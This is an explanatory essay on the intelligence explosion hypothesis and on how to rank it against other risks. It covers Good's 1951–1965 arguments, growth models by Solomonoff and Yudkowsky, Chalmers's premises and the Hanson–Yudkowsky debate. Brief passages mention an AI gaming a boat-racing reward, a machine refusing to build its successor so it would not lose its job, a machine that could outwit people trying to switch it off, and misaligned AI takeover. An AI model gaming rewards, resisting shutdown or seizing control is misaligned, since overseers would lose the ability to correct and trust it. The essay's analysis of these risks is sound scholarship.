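# The Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis and the Case for Ranking It as a Low-Priority Risk

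## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means to rank a risk

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of AI systems designs a more capable one, and their ability rises far beyond the human level within a short time. Designing an AI system is intellectual work, so a machine that did all intellectual work better than people would also design AI systems better than people. The system it designed would be an even better designer. People disagree about whether the gains would keep growing from one generation to the next or shrink until the process stalled.

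The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the phrase, in 1965. The Singularity Institute, a charity founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, shifted some years later to campaigning on the danger that such an explosion might pose. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2011 Alexander Kruel gave his reasons for ranking that danger low in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. The ranking mattered in practice to anyone deciding whether to donate to the Institute.

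### The terms

General AI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, which Good called an "ultraintelligent machine", outperforms even the most capable people in virtually every field of thought. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* gives these definitions and adds that there is no agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. A threshold is hard to set because AI ability is uneven. A system can solve advanced mathematics problems and still make basic errors in a long project. Superintelligence may therefore have no clear date of arrival, and people can disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies.

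Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves the design of itself or its successor, and the improved system does the same. The term is much broader than "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even when humans still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. In that broad sense it is already under way, since AI companies use AI to write code for new AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts this process as an intelligence explosion only if it is strong enough to sustain itself, so that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of hardware and human researchers stopped growing.

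Another recent definition is based on speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably getting close. Under this definition, a burst of fast progress that levelled off early would count as an explosion even if it never reached Good's endpoint, a machine far above the human level.

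Compute is the computing hardware and running time available to train, test and run AI systems. Improving AI through better hardware is slow because factories take years to build and equip, while better software can be used on existing machines almost at once. Chan and colleagues focus on this faster software loop. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that AI systems reach expert level at research and need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

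Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what its designers intended. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a harmless case. Developers trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it scored. The program steered the boat in circles, collecting points, instead of winning the race. The designers had asked for something slightly different from what they wanted, and they found out by watching. The worry about a misaligned superintelligence is that people might discover the mismatch in the same way and be unable to stop the system.

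An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt and flourished, because the loss would not be permanent.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about the intelligence explosion often slide between four claims:

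1. An intelligence explosion is possible.
2. It is likely within some stated time.
3. It would be catastrophic.
4. The next unit of money or work does more good when it goes to this risk than when it goes to another.

Only the claim about the next unit of money or work is about priority. The others help to support it, but someone can accept all of them and still reject it, for instance because they think nobody knows how to use money to reduce the risk. Someone can also think an explosion is fairly unlikely and still want to fund work on it.

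Possibility is the weakest of the four, and showing that an explosion is possible is far from showing that one will happen. Bales and colleagues point out that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the two most extended philosophical treatments of the idea, both recognized this gap. A disaster or a shortage of resources could interrupt the process, or people could decide not to start it.

A claim about likelihood needs a date and an event that an observer could recognise. Forecasters choose different events. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites two predictions. In August 2025 a group of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute counts gains in software efficiency as if they were extra hardware. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder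 of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasters may disagree, but the two figures don't measure by how much, because they are for different events. Neither event would by itself be an explosion in Good's sense, since the faster growth might fade after a year and the successor might be only a little better. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* forecasts a third event, the arrival of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, and gives it a somewhat under 50% chance of happening in 2027.

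An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be a catastrophe, even if it were certain to happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes medical advances that greatly lengthen healthy life and enough material wealth to give everyone what a billionaire has now. It also describes a takeover by misaligned AI and a takeover by the people who control the superintelligence, which could happen without any misalignment. Chan and colleagues also expect an explosion to bring both benefits and dangers sooner, but they are especially concerned about timing because some defences depend on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

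Opinions vary widely on how likely the bad outcome is. Bales and colleagues find a small group who consider human extinction the default result of advanced AI, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth serious attention, and others who doubt the risk is even that high. Some of the catastrophes they survey could happen without an intelligence explosion. A commenter under Kruel's post made the same point years earlier, arguing that a capable AI with a good model of the world and the wrong goals could do great harm without ever improving itself. Someone who rejects the explosion hypothesis may therefore still have reason to worry about AI.

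Calling a risk low-priority means comparing it with other risks. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) starts from the premise that humanity faces many existential threats and has limited resources to spend on them, so the question is how to divide those resources. Kruel seems to have come to that question late. One of the first commenters on his post told him that he apparently objected to the explosion as "a risk among other risks" more than as a risk on its own, and suggested a title with the words "Low-Priority Global Risk" in it. The title changed accordingly, but the post's web address still contains what looks like the earlier one, *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*. The earlier title fits most of the text better, since Kruel argues mainly about whether an explosion would happen and how dangerous it would be, and leaves readers to work out how it ranks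 against other risks.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, devised a method for such rankings, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed it further. The aim is to estimate how much good one more unit of resources would do. Since that is hard to guess directly, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three factors:

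- Scale: how much better would the world be if somebody solved the whole problem? For a risk, this depends on how probable the disaster is and how bad it would be.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: if the resources going to the problem doubled, what share of it would they solve?
- Neglectedness: how much money and work already goes to it?

Multiplied together, the factors give back the quantity at issue:

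> good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The last term explains why neglect raises a problem's priority. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has a million, but adds only 0.01% to the budget of a field that has ten billion. Extra money also has diminishing returns, because the people already working on a problem have taken the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of the charity Malaria Consortium, which sends treatments first to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest, then, with more money, to regions where the same treatment saves fewer lives. As a rule of thumb, a problem that gets ten times the resources of another of similar size is about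 ten times harder to make progress on.

Suppose a donor has a billion dollars to give to work on one of two risks, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Risk A has a 10% chance of happening, and risk B has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Invented figures | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Money already going to prevention each year | 10 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars |
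| Share of the risk that a doubling of that money would remove | 1% | 5% |
| Share that one more billion would remove | a thousandth | a twentieth |
| Resulting fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.01 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

One more billion raises the budget for A by only a tenth, so it removes roughly a tenth of 1% of the risk. The same billion doubles the budget for B. A donor who wants to prevent as much catastrophe as possible should give to B, where the money does five times as much good, even though B is ten times less likely. A is a low-priority risk in this comparison, but that doesn't make it unreal or small, since the chance of disaster is still one in ten.

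The 80,000 Hours scoring scale gives the same answer. Every two points represent a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. For scale, removing A's 10% risk of extinction scores 16 points, and removing B's 1% risk scores 14. For neglectedness, A gets 2 points because annual spending on it is ten billion dollars, and B gets 4 because spending is one billion. For tractability, A gets 4 points because doubling the resources would solve 1% of the problem, and B gets about 5.4 because doubling them would solve 5%. The totals are 22 for A and 23.4 for B, and the gap of 1.4 points is a factor of five in B's favor.

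Only a large change in probability would reverse the result. If a billion dollars removes only a thousandth of risk A, the chance of A would have to rise from 10% to 50% just to match B. By contrast, a small absolute change in tractability is enough to reverse it. If the billion removed a hundredth of A instead of a thousandth, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 0.1 points, and A would beat B by two to one. Tractability is also the number people know least about. 80,000 Hours call it typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires a prediction about work that nobody has done yet. Predictions about malaria can draw on past programmes, but there is no record of averted intelligence explosions to learn from.

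A ranking also holds only for the next unit of resources. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the money buys about the same progress. On that assumption, the first extra billion for risk B buys 0.05 points, but the next 0.05 points cost two billion, the next four billion, and the next eight billion. In that last stage, a billion spent on B buys about 0.006 points, less than the 0.01 it would have bought if spent on A. A risk can therefore stop being a low priority, even if the risk itself hasn't changed, because other people have funded the alternatives.

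A ranking also depends on how each problem is defined. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, because whoever draws the boundary can draw it around the promising part. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". Someone who ranks the intelligence explosion has to decide whether the entry covers only runaway self-improvement or every way in which advanced AI might go wrong, and has to count spending on the same basis. The order also depends on values. 80,000 Hours measure scale mainly by the effect on future generations, which raises any existential risk far above a problem that harms only people now alive. A reader who gives future people less weight will get a different order. In presenting their own list of the most pressing problems, 80,000 Hours warn that such comparisons are "very messy and uncertain", and they are fairly sure that some of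 the order is wrong.

Kruel's best-known figure affects only the scale of the problem. He doubted that anyone could justify the conclusion that the probability of an intelligence explosion is "easily larger than 1%". If he is right, the scale shrinks by a factor of ten for a reader who had previously believed 10%. His doubt leaves open how many people already work on the problem and how much doubling their efforts would achieve. In the invented example, the risk with a 1% chance is the one that deserves the money.

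## Good's argument for an ultraintelligent machine, 1951–1965

Irving John Good was a British statistician who spent part of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, where he worked with Alan Turing and helped build and program some of the first electronic computers. People who quote him on the intelligence explosion nearly always use one paragraph from a 1965 paper. He had been developing the argument in that paragraph since 1951, and his earlier texts explain some steps that he later covered quickly.

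### From self-programming to an explosion

In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) reviewed D. R. Hartree's textbook on calculating machines. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves", which Good took to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good found the question exciting because a machine that approached or surpassed human thought could become a modern oracle. He guessed that a machine would probably go from inferior to superior when it could do its own programming. He also thought that a machine's ability to think depended mostly on software. If later machines could think, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently, with a suitable program.

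The review includes a threshold but no runaway process. Still, programming is a skill that a machine could apply to itself, and Good cited this page eleven years later when he wrote about an "explosive" development in science.

Good described the explosion itself in a lecture at IBM in December 1958 on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), defines an organisation as learning if it changes its procedure in the light of experience and tends to improve it. The method it uses to make those changes is also a procedure, so it can learn to improve that method as well, and so on. A machine that noticed when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself for it, and so improve without a teacher. Good could describe a test for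 recognising an improvement in simple cases, such as points that fall into clusters, but he had no general test, and suggested that the machine should favour simple hypotheses in the meantime.

At the end of the lecture he imagined a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that was good enough to design an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He expected people to go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones, because a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size. He therefore especially valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

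### From the lizard to the baby Newton

Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 collection, and wrote a chapter for it called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". In it he tried to work out which part of building an intelligent machine would be hard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. So the main problem was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Programs of the time could already play draughts, which a lizard can't, so Good was in effect suggesting that the abilities that look clever in a person may be the easy ones to build.

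Good expected the steps after the lizard machine to get relatively cheaper. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but a "baby Newton", or something better, would cost only a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and have it design a successor that was bigger and yet much cheaper for what it did. Science would then "unquestionably" develop explosively, with giant strides in medicine every month. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. Like Chan and colleagues' definition, his covers a burst that later tails off.

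The argument's weak point is its use of evolutionary time to measure difficulty. In the IBM lecture, Good had called natural evolution extremely wasteful and blind. If he was right, the long time evolution took to produce the lizard may reflect how evolution works more than how hard lizards are to build. The short time it took to get from ape to Newton may be an equally poor guide to how hard that step would be for an engineer.

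Good considered that the process might stall because machines had a ceiling. They might search vast stores of information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, but mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion would then lie with specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way through the ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. In a note to the chapter, he mentioned one possible cause of a ceiling, which was that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can grow too large. This would explain why genius seems close to madness, and why people in general are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that the head is already about as large as it can be without making people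 top-heavy.

A bracketed editorial comment after the chapter, signed "A. Ed.", raises a different obstacle. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The comment's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection applies to any field whose remaining problems are hard enough to slow a machine much better than people at research.

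Good also wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict. He was fairly relaxed about how this would happen. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge.

### The argument of 1965

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed all this into three sentences near the start of a long paper, most of which is about how brains store and recall meaning. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

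1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design machines far better than any person can.
4. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
5. That machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. It will do so, and each successor will do the same.
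7. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the two before it. Step 5 needs a further argument. People designed the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, so it ought to be able to improve on its own design. This assumes that a better design exists, so the ceiling matters here too. It also assumes that the machine's designers worked alone. Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but a real project would employ a large team. A machine that was better than every member of the team might still be a worse designer than the whole team, at least until there were several copies of it.

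Good wrote that the machine "could" design better machines and that an explosion "would" then follow, so he needed step 6 to connect the two claims. He considered one way step 6 might fail. In a science fiction story he knew, a machine refused to design its successor because it didn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. His answer covers a selfish machine, but not people who decide to stop the process or can't pay for the equipment.

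### The missing premise

Even if all six steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "better" doesn't specify how large the improvement is or how much time and money it takes.

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine has an ability of 10, in invented units, and designs a successor with an ability of 11. After that, each gain might be half the previous one, or each machine might be 10% better than its predecessor.

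| Machine | Ability if gains halve | Ability if gains stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 10 | 10 |
| 1st successor | 11 | 11 |
| 2nd successor | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| 5th successor | 11.94 | 16.1 |
| 10th successor | 11.998 | 25.9 |
| 50th successor | just under 12 | 1,174 |

The halving gains are 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. Their total never passes 2, because each new gain covers only half of the remaining distance. In the other version, ability after *n* generations is 10 × 1.1ⁿ, which eventually passes any number. Every machine in the middle column designs a better one, as Good's premises require, but there is no intelligence explosion. The first step is the same in both columns, so someone who saw only that step could not tell which process had begun.

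Even if each generation's gain is smaller than the last, the total can grow without limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do this, but they take 12,367 generations to add up to 10, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The time each design takes matters as much as the size of each improvement. If each machine is 10% better and takes a year to design, ability grows tenfold in about 24 years. If each design takes twice as long as the last, starting from one year, the tenth successor arrives after 1,023 years. If each takes half as long, the design times are 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 years and so on, the same series that limits ability in the table, and on paper an infinite number of generations fits into two years.

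Cost is another problem. If the first machine cost the $100 million Good gave in his lecture and each successor cost ten times as much as the last, the fifth successor would cost $10 trillion. In 1962 Good avoided this problem by imagining that people would ask for a "far more economical" machine, but asking for one doesn't show that it is possible.

So the argument needs a further premise, roughly that each generation improves on the last by at least a fixed proportion, without the time and resources required growing too fast. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later supplied a version of it, assuming that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good probably thought the premise too obvious to state, but most of the later dispute is about it.

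In August 1962, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no need to build a machine as clever as a man, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, a machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent. He took Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

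This reply to Bowden works if the guess is right, but the economics look worse if ultraintelligence costs a thousand times as much as human-level ability. The guess also covers only the step from the human level to far above it, which people take and pay for, and not the later steps, where the machines do the designing.

Good did not derive the factor of two. Elsewhere in the paper he priced artificial neurons at ten dollars each, and at a fixed price, double the money buys double the neurons. But he also reported an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and added, presumably as a joke, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. The whale is still a problem for the view that size is enough. Good could have replied that electronics would have other advantages, since he expected it to run about a million times faster than the brain. Bowden can also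 be answered without Good's guess about the factor of two. Once somebody has written the software for a human-level machine, another copy costs only the computer time, and Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of automated researchers at a single company relies on this.

### What the machine would be worth

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive, so he tried to estimate its value. A writer named Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. Good suggested a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted, however, that anyone would spend more than about a thousandth of Keynes's value to build it.

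> value of the machine = 10⁶ × 10¹¹ pounds = 10¹⁷ pounds
>
> money available = 10⁻³ × 10¹¹ pounds = 10⁸ pounds
>
> break-even chance of success = 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹

On these figures, a chance of one in a billion would justify spending 100 million pounds. Good also stated a break-even chance, but the online transcription of his paper prints it as "108", followed by a note to check the superscript. That could be 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million) with the minus sign lost, which is ten times the chance his other figures imply. He may have rounded or left himself a margin, but on either figure a very small chance would justify the spending.

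The chance of success would have to be assumed to be small, because the money would buy so little. Good thought that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. A hundred million pounds was then about 280 million dollars, enough for 28 million artificial neurons at ten dollars each, or roughly half of one per cent of the five billion he counted in the human cortex. He added that even this sum might be difficult to obtain without first building the machine.

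A larger problem than the exponent is that Good did the sum as if the machine's value were certain to be positive. He had written that it was worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. Suppose a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good. If a working machine had a 40% chance of turning out badly, its average value would be only a fifth of a megakeynes (0.6 minus 0.4), and the break-even chance of success would rise to five in a billion. At 50%, its average value would be zero, and above 50%, no chance of success, however high, would justify spending anything.

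Good's calculation also doesn't rank the machine against other projects. He compared building it with keeping the money, and when the prize is a megakeynes, or 10¹⁷ pounds, almost any project that could conceivably affect human survival will pass that test. Spending a hundred million pounds on preventing nuclear war would also pass if it lowered the chance of losing a future worth that much by one in a billion.

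### Survival, extinction and the dates

Good opened the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He had based it on talks, the first of which he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat thinks that Good saw humanity beset by war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, and believed that only better thinking could save it. That fits Good's remark that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". But Good gave no argument in the paper for his claim that humanity would perish without the machine.

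Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Barrat points out, people who quote the passage often leave out the condition. The condition is strange because Good didn't claim to know how to control the machine and expected to ask it. A hostile machine's instructions would be worthless, so asking helps only if the machine is willing to answer honestly, and such a machine would already meet most of the condition.

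Good (1970) returned to the dangers and proposed an association to deal with them. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, reports his warning that switching off the power might not work against a machine that could outwit people, so they would have to attend to its motivations. He also argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider the possibility. He was now justifying worry about the machine with the same reasoning, based on a small chance and a vast stake, that he had used in 1965 to justify building it.

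Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, "for what it is worth". In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was better at predicting the method. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language well, though he also thought miniature radio transmitters might connect the neurons.

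The missed dates are evidence that Good underestimated the difficulty of building the first ultraintelligent machine, but they don't count against his claim that such a machine would start an intelligence explosion, because none had been built. They do matter for setting priorities, since someone who took his 1978 guess seriously in 1962 would have thought there were sixteen years left to prepare, and might have dropped slower work, such as training young researchers, that would have had time to pay off.

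By 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote this in a third-person biography that the IEEE Computer Society requested when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year. He also wrote that he thought "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his longtime assistant and friend, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it.

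This short note gives one reason and no probabilities. Its words about machines taking over suggest that Good had not come to doubt the explosion. He had named both outcomes as early as the IBM lecture, but had now changed which one he expected. His reason also departs from his view in 1962, when he supposed that rival American and Russian machines would settle their differences by merging. If his later view was right, the megakeynes counts as a loss, and by his own arithmetic it would be worth 100 million pounds to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the machine being built.

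## Later writers turn the argument into a model of growth, 1985–2014

Between 1985 and 2014, several writers tried to supply the premise missing from Good's argument, using equations or evidence. Much of their disagreement is over the value of one exponent.

### Solomonoff's shrinking halving times

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the work of computer scientists halves the price of computing about every four years. If machines could do computer science, and there were as many of them as human computer scientists, the community would double in size and the price should halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial computer scientists, and the halving time would shrink again.

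He wrote this as two equations. Let *s* be the size of the community, counting both people and machines, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Let *m* be the yearly spending on machines.

> ds/dt = m·x
>
> d(ln x)/dt = a·s

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy computing power. In the second, the proportional rate at which computing gets cheaper depends on how large the community is. Solomonoff set *a* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give:

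> ds/dt = m + a(s² − 1)/2

Once *s* is large, the squared term dominates, so doubling the community quadruples the speed at which it grows. For any positive spending, *s* reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first year's money buys a tenth of the original community's capacity, that date is about 11 years away. Cutting the budget to a tenth delays it by only about ten years. Without the feedback, the halving time would stay at four years, and the original budget would make the community only about 4.3 times its original size in those 11 years.

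Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and claimed only that hundredfold growth in those 11 years seemed very likely. He was least confident that the price would keep falling. Past declines had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and his confidence in those not yet discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past". His second equation also assumes, without discussion, that a researcher achieves the same proportional gain however many gains others have already made.

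### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Solomonoff's machines do what human scientists do, in greater numbers. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that this left out the main change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog time.

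Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called its arrival a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point. He could offer only analogies for what would follow. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and he supposed that a mind beyond ours would have a similar advantage over us. If he was right, a growth equation might describe the approach to superintelligence but would not reliably predict what came afterwards, and confident forecasts of disaster would be unreliable for the same reason.

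He did describe what people would see if no singularity were coming. In the early 2000s, computer hardware would stop improving at its old rate because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have some very powerful machines, but progress would end.

Vinge also thought competition would drive people to build the successors. He thought each step in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

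### Chalmers's premises and obstacles

Chalmers set the argument out in 2010 so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long.
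2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each of the three premises has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so all three premises could come true too slowly for most people to call the result an explosion.

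Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on people building the first AI with a method they can extend, so that improving the method yields a more intelligent system. Biological reproduction isn't such a method, and neither is copying a brain neuron by neuron, since a more accurate copy of a person is no more intelligent than the person. Programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved, so Chalmers thought the second premise plausible.

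The third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. The thesis rules out gains that shrink with each generation, but it only has to hold for one type of system, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers had little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. That comparison may support large returns to ability within the human range, but it can't show whether those returns hold up after many generations of machines. He thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the whole argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, he expressed mild disappointment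 that none had focused on the thesis.

He sorted the ways an explosion might fail into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Human intelligence may be near an upper limit, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may shrink.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that feeds on itself may not bring others with it. Programming skill might explode without any matching gain in the ability to do science, wage war or make peace.
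- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines may have the ability to build a successor and not use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, reluctance or outside prevention.

Of these, Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, or active prevention, was most likely to stop an explosion. Vinge had thought competition would defeat any attempt at prevention. When Chalmers discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff sided with Vinge, agreeing that the United States wouldn't block the research because a foreign power might then get there first.

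### Yudkowsky and the evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an AI theorist at MIRI, looked for evidence bearing on the proportionality thesis. He used a nuclear reactor to explain what he was looking for. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, the factor was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give the same factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

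The delay before reinvestment matters as well as the return, and new software involves far less delay than new chip factories. Yudkowsky described a "fizzle", in which the factor is below 1; a "combustion", in which it is slightly above 1 and growth gradually speeds up across the economy; and an "explosion", in which it is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick.

The argument that self-improvement would fizzle is that most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step of progress. If 1,000 units of work bring a return of 3 (the logarithm of 1,000), adding the 3 to the original work and trying again brings a return of 3.001. Yudkowsky replied that human ancestors don't fit this pattern. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but it would have to be much larger if every modest gain in intelligence needed vastly more hardware.

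Yudkowsky also considered the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking added little to fitness, evolution should favour a smaller brain. Instead, hominid brains grew while their internal organisation improved, which suggests that better organisation made additional neurons more useful. On Yudkowsky's rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million, so later improvements don't seem to have taken longer. Natural selection produced these gains through steady external pressure, whereas a machine that improved itself would apply its own growing ability, and so should make similar gains at an accelerating rate.

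The evidence has gaps, some of which Yudkowsky acknowledged. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, and he accepted that this could explain the apparent acceleration even if the returns to selection were constant. Fitness is also an imperfect measure of thinking. If everyone competes for the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer can lead to many more offspring, but a machine trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such advantage.

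The objection to Good's use of evolutionary time applies here too, since engineers may find different steps hard than evolution did. Yudkowsky argued that engineers should generally do better than evolution, which almost never produces a freely rotating wheel because the half-built versions are useless. That advantage would make the whole task easier, but it doesn't show which steps are hard. The fossil record also ends at the human level, roughly where Good's explosion would begin. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has found a reason why the difficulty would rise sharply at exactly that point, and that people reason badly enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

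### One project or a whole economy

Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in blog posts that MIRI later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected AI to speed up a whole economy of competing and trading firms.

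Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team had a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing working by 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

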